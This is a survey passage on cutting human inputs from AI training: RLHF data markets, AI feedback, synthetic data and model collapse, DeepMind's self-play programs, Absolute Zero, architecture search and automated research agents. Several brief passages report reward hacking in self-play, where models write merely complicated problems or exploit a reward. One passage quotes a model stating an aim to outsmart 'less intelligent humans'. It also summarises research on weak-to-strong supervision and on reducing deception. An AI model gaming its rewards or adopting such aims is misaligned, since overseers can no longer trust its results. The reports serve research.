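2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking $K$ answers settles $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. A reward model learned to predict these preferences.
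3. The language model then practised on about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored its answers.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the model learned from a fairly noisy signal.

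The rankings contained very little information. Putting nine answers in order takes $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, all 33,000 together would hold about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. That is too little to have taught GPT-3 history or grammar. The rankings mostly trained it to favor, among the answers it could already write, the ones people wanted to read.

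### Expert problems and simulated workplaces

Feedback of this kind made chatbots pleasant to use but not reliable at professional work. Few fields have automatic checks like those for programming, so AI companies have been paying professionals to create them.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes this work from a worker's perspective. Katya, a pseudonymous writer, had lost her content marketing work to automation and took a job through Mercor, which sells training data. She joined several hundred people inventing questions that chatbot users might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started and was cancelled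 within the week.

A list of criteria like this serves as the rubric for a judge model, which turns the expert's judgment into a reward for reinforcement learning.

Some tasks also need a place to work. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and a financial data terminal in which a model can click and type. A task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. The people they interviewed, and other reports they cite, gave prices such as these:

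| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling such environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. The first environments covered mathematics and programming. Barber and Denain found that the main growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

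These tasks also stop being useful as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Better models therefore need harder tasks, which have to be written by people with more expertise. Finding these experts is apparently easier than checking their work, partly because some of them have a language model do the work for them.

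Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who does the better-paid work: corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. In law, medicine and finance, the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. Katya's experience suggests that a year's earnings may be much lower than these advertised hourly rates imply.

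Estimates of the total cost are rough. willdepue puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year, not counting work inside the AI companies. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data now costs more than the computing used to train frontier models. Barber and Denain say that spending on computing is still far larger than spending on environments. They compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year with the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Both claims may be true, because research computing includes many experiments besides the final model's training, and environments are only one kind of human data.

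This market is some of the best evidence that machine learning still depends on people. If skill at mathematics carried over easily to accounting, developers would have less reason to buy accounting tasks, and one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer especially well. But developers also pay for reliability, because a model that does 99% of a job may be worth far less than one that does all of it. Heavy spending on a field therefore doesn't prove that the model started out incompetent there.

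### When models label for models

Language models now do much of the work that InstructGPT's contractors did. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced one influential method. People at Anthropic wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model answered provocative requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, producing about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness without human labels. These comparisons trained a reward model. Anthropic still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

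Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The figure for human feedback was 73%, too close to count as a real difference. In a test of harmless conversation, judges rated 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The labelling model had itself learned from human text, and usually from human preferences too, so its standards still came indirectly from people.

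Models can also replace the people who write demonstrations. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%, so good worked solutions evidently remain very valuable even when the reward is exact.

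Distillation can also copy a style without the ability behind it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the smaller models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming that the copied answers did not cover.

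Li and Deng's rule that machine-made data can only match the best algorithms of the time has proved too strict. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, by 56.1% to 50.6%, and on competition mathematics, by 80.4% to 74.6%. This is possible because developers can filter a teacher model's output, so a teacher that is right only some of the time can still produce a training set in which nearly every answer is right. But filtering can't add facts that the student model never saw or lacks the capacity to store, and on a test of short factual questions Phi-4 scored 3.0% to GPT-4o's 39.4%.

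Synthetic text can also help a model learn more from a small amount of human text. In *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Yang treats the limited supply of human data as one of three human-imposed limits on what models can do. In an earlier paper, *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues started with 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each one and wrote 455 million tokens of new passages about how they were related. After training on these passages, a smaller model's accuracy on questions about the originals rose from about 39% to about 56%, without access to the originals during the test. Training on the originals alone did not help. The synthetic passages contained little new information, but they repeated the same facts in enough different ways for the model to learn them.

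Quality falls when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase has one chance in 10,000 of appearing in each sentence, a sample of 10,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained on that sample may never produce it. Errors also build up. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

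Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If $E_1$ is the error of a model trained on real data, then after $n$ generations

$$E_n = n\,E_1 \;\text{ if new data replace the old}, \qquad E_n \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1 \;\text{ if they are added to the old}$$

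Replacing the data makes the error 100 times as large after 100 generations, while adding to it never doubles the error. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Developers therefore have to keep their original human data to avoid collapse, but they don't necessarily need new human data. They do need it if they want the model to know about later events.

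## Self-play and the removal of human inputs

Some game-playing programs learn without any human data. They use self-play, in which a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the idea back to TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon this way in the 1990s. The early programs still depended on people for hand-made features or starting values. Between 2015 and 2019 the AI company DeepMind built four programs that needed less and less of this help:

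| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | (starting point) | human games, hand-made features, rules, search method, network design | 5–0 against the European Go champion, 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero | human games, hand-made features | rules, symmetries of the Go board, board encoding, search method, network design | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
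| AlphaZero | symmetries, most tuning for each game | rules, board encoding, search method, network design | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero; also beat the best chess and shogi programs |
| MuZero | rules, inside the search | the game itself, reward, encoding, search method, network design | level with AlphaZero on board games; 20 times a human tester's score on the median Atari game |

### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described a program with two neural networks. The policy network, which suggested moves, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win, which it learned from games the policy network had played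 against itself. A tree search, like the one in chess programs but based on sampling, used both networks to look ahead.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and five months later a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind (2017) described its long-term aim as superhuman performance "with no human input". AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random parameters and saw only the stones on the board. A single network gave a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. Training repeated these steps:

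1. The program played against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which followed promising moves until it reached a position that the search had not yet examined. The network then evaluated that position.
2. The program counted how often the simulations had tried each move. These counts usually favoured stronger moves than the network's first guess, because the search had looked at what might happen next. The program used them to choose its move.
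3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. The program stored each position with its search counts and the final result.
4. Training moved the network's first guesses towards the search counts, and its forecasts towards the results.
5. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over the job of producing games.

In each position, a simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

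$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average forecast over the positions the search has reached through move $a$. $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $k$ sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as $N(a)$ grows, so the search gradually shifts from moves with a high network probability to moves with a high average forecast.

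The loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- $z$ is the result for the player whose turn it is, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's forecast of it.
- $\pi_a$ is move $a$'s share of the search counts, and $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave it.
- $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, and $c$ is a small constant that discourages large ones.

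Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search spends 10%, 80% and 10% of its simulations on them. The middle term is about 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions exactly. If the network forecast a result of 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Nobody has to label anything, because $\pi$ comes from the search and $z$ from the rules.

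After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because the new program also had a better architecture. Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately, and each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

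AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used hand-made features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. In another test, the team trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict human moves instead of learning from self-play. This version played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught version became the stronger player within a day. Human games seem to have helped the program early in training without raising the level it finally reached.

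### AlphaZero and MuZero

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), therefore didn't use this method. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

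AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Stockfish was a leading program whose evaluation function experts had refined for years. AlphaZero also won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo and lost 8. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was evidently much better at choosing which moves to consider. The network learned this selectivity from 44 million training games, which DeepMind generated on 5,000 specialised chips.

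People still wrote the rules into AlphaZero's search, which used them to work out the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced this part with a network. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next $K = 5$ moves:

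$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,l^r(u_k, r_k) + l^v(z_k, v_k) + l^p(\pi_k, p_k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u_k$ is the actual reward $k$ moves later and $r_k$ is the predicted one. The terms $l^r$, $l^v$ and $l^p$ measure the three kinds of error. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that in Atari games $z_k$ is an estimate of future points. The formula doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board, so the program can represent the game in any way that helps it predict.

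MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. On 57 Atari video games its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester gets 100%. People still supplied the following:

- the game itself, as a program that carried out the moves and enforced the rules
- the reward, which was the result in board games and the points in Atari games
- the allowed actions, including a list of legal moves in the current position (the search had to learn which moves would be legal later)
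- the encoding of the board or screen
- the search method and the design of the networks
- the hyperparameters, some of which differed between board games and Atari, such as 800 simulations per move for one and 50 for the other

Schrittwieser and colleagues also reintroduced knowledge of the rules through the input encoding. They gave MuZero the last eight positions in Go and shogi but the last 100 in chess, because they knew that some chess draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.

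### Marcus's argument about blank slates

The AlphaGo Zero paper said that the program had learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. He wrote

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$. But DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules, and had decided to use symmetry for Go and leave it out for chess. Marcus also pointed to an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games without rules or tree search. He suspected that it would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo's success showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin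 with".

DeepMind's own measurements support him on tree search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero without search on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

The usual response is that this built-in knowledge is very general. The same search and nearly the same network were used for three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a form of general learning, though limited to those three. The idea of considering an opponent's replies is not specific to chess. Marcus granted that AlphaZero's mechanisms might well be enough for other two-player games in which both sides see everything and chance plays no part.

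MuZero, released nearly two years later, partly tested Marcus's argument. He had expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either, and that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge. MuZero did add a mechanism (Marcus's $a$), the network that predicts the next state, but it needed less knowledge of the rules (his $k$) and played just as well. Marcus was right that these programs are not blank slates, but he seems to have overestimated how much knowledge of particular games they needed.

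His objection to the trained programs is stronger. A person who plays Go can switch to a smaller board, lose on purpose or learn a new game from a friend's explanation. AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. For each new game, people had to write the rules as a program, choose an encoding and run the training again. This was far less work than building Stockfish, but much more than writing a prompt for a language model.

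### Absolute Zero

Self-play suits games because a copy of the player is always an equally matched opponent and the rules determine who won. Most other tasks have no such opponent or rules, so in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for substitutes in programming. One language model both set the tasks and solved them, and running the code in Python showed whether its answers were correct.

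Every task involved a program, an input and an output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write the program from some examples and a short description. Training went as follows:

1. The model saw a few of its earlier tasks and wrote a new one that was meant to be different.
2. Python ran the program. It rejected the task if the program crashed, used forbidden packages or gave different results on two runs.
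3. The model tried to solve the accepted tasks, and Python checked its answers.
4. Training rewarded the model both for correct answers and for setting useful tasks.

If $s$ is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets zero. The only example Zhao and colleagues provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

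Self-play raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained mainly for coding, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model had reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code. Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points from self-play, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human-selected problems.

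The pretrained model seems to matter a great deal. Among the coding models, self-play added 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion, and the smallest model stopped improving early on tasks like those it practised. People also chose the three kinds of task, the prompts, the checks and the reward formulas. Zhao and colleagues tested some of these choices on a general 7-billion-parameter model. Its score fell by 3.5 points when it practised only on predicting outputs, and by 1.4 when training no longer rewarded it for setting good tasks. The human choice of task types therefore contributed more than what the model learned about setting tasks.

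People also had to watch what the model was learning. The Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

### Where the gains level off

Several later papers found that this kind of self-play soon stops helping. R-Zero is a similar method in which one copy of a model sets questions for another. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, because the questions look different but exercise the same few skills. R-Diverse measures variety by the skills a question requires, and it kept improving through all five rounds tested. *Tool-R0* (2026) applied self-play to using software tools. Its smaller models peaked around the third round, while a model with 3 billion parameters was still improving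 after five.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) also found little gain after the third of six rounds, and concluded that self-play "cannot bootstrap infinitely". But the methods it studied learn by imitation, so one would expect their gains to level off. The result is weaker evidence about methods like Absolute Zero, where a program checks each answer.

The check on new tasks is essential. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) removed it from a coding system much like Absolute Zero, and training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested. The same thing happened in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, so the quirks of Python did not cause the collapse.

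Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, blame the plateaus on reward hacking. A model rewarded more for harder problems can learn to write ones that are merely complicated. They worked on theorems in the formal language Lean, where a proof checker verifies each answer. A "Conjecturer" wrote easier problems related to unsolved theorems, and a "Guide", another copy of the same model, scored them for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, over 80% of the new problems ended up with awkward either-or conclusions.

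With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model. The comparison favors the small model, which had up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem over 200 rounds, while the large model had four. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is a better baseline. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results of both methods and estimated that self-play's final solve rate would be 7% higher. Their formula assumes that progress eventually levels off, so the estimate doesn't test whether self-play could keep improving the model indefinitely.

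The improvement also depended on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by reading generated problems, noting their flaws and telling the Guide to give lower scores to problems that had them. *SPADE* mentions another system, PasoDoble, that improved beyond R-Zero's plateau by drawing on pretraining text, which is also a human input.

Most of this work stays in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are available. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) attempts to go beyond these fields by training a model to detect made-up claims, using synthetic answers from other copies of the model. The training signal is presumably less reliable than a proof checker, since a model asked to write a faithful answer can still make a mistake.

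### Self-play without pretraining

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the pretrained model as well. They started with two randomly initialized networks. A generator wrote short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and a learner tried to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. Neither network trained on human text or other natural data.

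The learner nevertheless got better at predicting text, images, music and speech. Its loss on each followed the formula

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, and $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. The rate of improvement, $\alpha$, was comparable to that of models that train directly on natural data. Programs drawn at random from the same language helped much more slowly, so the generator's choices mattered. Cowsik and colleagues also tried artificial sentences from grammars that people had designed. These helped a lot with language but less consistently with other kinds of data.

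People still chose the programming language, the architecture and the reward. The first reward they considered favoured output that was hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by producing random bytes. After trying several alternatives, they chose one that favours programs that teach the learner things consistent with what it has recently been learning. They also used web text and DNA sequences to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, so some information from natural data still entered the training.

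If the formula holds, the constant $E$ is a floor that more computation would not lower. Some floor seems unavoidable, because a model can learn repetition and nested structure from arbitrary programs but cannot learn from them that Paris is the capital of France.

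## AI systems that design learning systems

Self-play can replace human examples, but people designed the networks and training procedures in all the systems above. Researchers have also tried to automate this design work, first with search programs and more recently with language models that write and test code.

### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, one program proposes networks and another trains and scores them. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented the best-known early version in 2017. Their "controller" was itself a small neural network, and it worked in a loop:

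1. The controller wrote a design for an image classifier, one layer at a time.
2. Another program built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images held back from training.
3. Reinforcement learning used the accuracy as a reward, which made the controller more likely to propose similar designs if the network had done well.

The controller tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) says this work was the first to show that such a controller could find networks competitive with hand-designed ones, although doing so took a very large amount of computation.

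In symbols, the search looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; S\big(a, \hat{\theta}(a)\big)$$

where $a$ is an architecture, $\hat{\theta}(a)$ stands for the parameters that training finds for it, and $S$ is the score on held-out examples. People no longer choose the architecture, but they choose $S$ and the search space $\mathcal{A}$, which is the set of designs the program may consider.

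Zoph and Le's search space contained an enormous number of networks, but all of them were convolutional, so the controller could not have produced a transformer. For each layer, the controller picked the height of a filter, its width and the number of filters, with four options for each. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible layers and 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, networks with 15 layers, even before counting the possible connections between layers.

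Later search spaces were often even narrower. People fixed the overall plan of the network, and the program designed only a small module, called a cell, that the plan repeated many times. People also chose the parts a cell could contain, mostly operations that had already worked well in hand-designed networks.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked cells at random from a popular space of this kind. The best one had an error of about 2.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 2.8% for a leading search method, and random search did slightly better than that method on a language task. If random designs do this well, the people who drew up the space must already have excluded most of the bad ones. Jeong and colleagues cite several other studies in which the search space mattered at least as much as the search method.

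Even in random search, a machine does real work by training and comparing the candidate designs. The success of random search in a narrow space is also weak evidence about wider spaces, where good designs are rare.

### AutoML-Zero and a discovered learning rule

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, searched a much wider space. It started from empty programs and had to fill in three functions: one to set up a model, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. It built these functions from simple mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The system repeatedly copied one of its better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

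This process rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It then found known refinements, such as adding noise to the inputs, and slightly outperformed a simple hand-designed network at telling apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Random search did far worse, as expected, because most programs in the search space do nothing useful. But the results fell far short of those of modern networks, and Jeong and colleagues call the computational cost prohibitive. People had supplied the labelled images, the score, the list of operations and the division into three functions.

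DeepMind automated a different part of the design in a reinforcement learning system that it described in *Nature* in 2025. People wrote the loss for AlphaGo Zero, which trained the network to move its forecasts towards the results of the games. In the newer system, a second network, the "meta-network", took in an agent's predictions and rewards over time and produced the targets that the agent should move towards. DeepMind trained many agents this way and adjusted the meta-network so that they earned more reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no fixed meaning, so the system had to learn a use for them.

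After training on 57 Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games and worked well on games not used in its training. This is stronger evidence than a better cell, because people had worked on such rules for decades. Still, people chose the games and their scores, the agents' architecture and the kinds of prediction agents could make, and they wrote the method for adjusting the meta-network.

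### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a language model improves the training code of a much smaller language model. The published version has three main files:

- `train.py` is the only file the agent may edit. It contains the network, the training procedure and their hyperparameters.
- `prepare.py` prepares the text and measures the results. The agent has to leave it alone.
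- `program.md` holds instructions in plain English, which a person writes. They cover what to try, what not to change and when to stop.

The agent changes the code, trains the small model for five minutes and checks a single number. It keeps the change if the number improves and undoes it otherwise. The number is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the text, in bits}}{\text{length of the text, in bytes}}$$

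A lower score is better. The measure does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so it allows a fair comparison between designs. Because of the time limit, a change that makes each training step more useful but much slower can worsen the score.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran 37 experiments overnight on a model for company data and reported a 19% gain.

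The four human inputs divide as follows:

| Input | Person or machine |
|---|---|
| Domain definition | person: a small language model that takes in text and predicts what comes next |
| Performance metric | person: bits per byte after a fixed training time |
| Architecture | both: a person wrote the first version, and the agent changed it |
| Labels | nobody attaches any, since the next part of the text is the answer, but a person chose the text |

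Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because the new agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Autoresearch does use the same loop of proposing, training and scoring as Zoph and Le did, but its search space is any program that fits in the file. A random search of that space would mostly produce code that does not run. The agent can search it because its language model has learned from human researchers' code and papers.

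Karpathy also says that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, either directly or through a more efficient substitute. People still have to find such a metric.

### A search space built by a language model

AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, divides the work between a language model and an older method, evolutionary search. The language model proposes complete networks, receives their results after a short training run, and proposes more. It then keeps the overall plan of the best network and turns up to 20 of its parts into slots, with as many as eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary search explores the resulting combinations, which number at most 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

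AgentNAS beat the published alternatives, including designs by experts, on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying heart recordings to predicting fluid flow. In classifying images projected onto a sphere, the error was 67.4% for the expert design, 45.1% for the language model's best network and 38.7% after the evolutionary search. Before that search, the language model's networks already beat the best published result on 10 tasks, so the model supplied much of the advantage by itself. These results come from one run per task, and some of the competing methods are several years older than the language model.

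For seven of the tasks, the model was given no description of what the data were about, only the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the loss, and whether a higher or lower score was better. It could examine the data, but it identified the subject only once, when the data were chess positions. AgentNAS won three of the seven tasks, the three for which the benchmark's makers thought an expert could hardly use knowledge of the subject to design a network.

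People therefore no longer have to define a search space for each new task. They still wrote the prompts, which were the same for all 17 tasks, and supplied the data and scores. Some human design knowledge also reached the system through research papers in the language model's training data, much as knowledge moved from architecture to data in vision transformers.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

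Over longer periods, agents have needed people to get them out of dead ends. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent an unusual vision transformer to improve. Ordinary attention lets different places in an image exchange information, but this design only allowed exchanges between feature maps, so many published techniques did not apply. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time.

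On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from the first idea that worked, adding a feed-forward layer to each block. Feed-forward layers are a standard part of a transformer, so the large gain probably reflects a weak starting point more than an unusually good idea. Eight of the next 12 ideas helped, but only six of the 29 after that did, and by very little. The agent kept adjusting settings after this had mostly stopped working.

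Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to published papers and let it change the code more freely. The share of ideas that involved new code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to climb again. They could not separate the effect of the papers from that of the other changes. People also stepped in when the agent moved to larger datasets, where some of its earlier settings were now harmful, and when it got stuck a second time.

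In the last phase, on ImageNet, 18 ideas raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent wrote in its notes that it should turn to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation. The human-written procedure was partly responsible, because it kept a change only if the result improved immediately, which discouraged ideas that would need several steps to improve the result. This was one agent working on one problem, so other agents may not get stuck in the same way.

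### Automated safety researchers

Two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme gave agents research problems instead of a single file to improve. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the problem was how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

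$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the strong model's score when trained with the new method, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's score, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If $s_{\text{weak}}$ were 60% and $s_{\text{strong}}$ were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

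In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery.

| | Weak-to-strong training | Ten kinds of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What people specified | problem, models, datasets, score, broad research directions | behaviours, models, benchmarks, score, computing budget, rules |
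| What agents did | proposed methods, wrote code, ran and analysed experiments | the same, and also built training data |
| Human baseline | two of the researchers tuned four known methods for seven days | 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea |
| Human result | PGR of 0.23 | behind the agents on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas |
| Agents' result | PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of agents' work, for about $18,000 | passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average |

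Neither comparison was quite equal. In the first study, nine agents worked in parallel and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. In the second, people could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. This disadvantage was larger because Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on several benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. An agent could see which benchmark its method had failed on and revise the method. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents can search for promising methods that people then refine.

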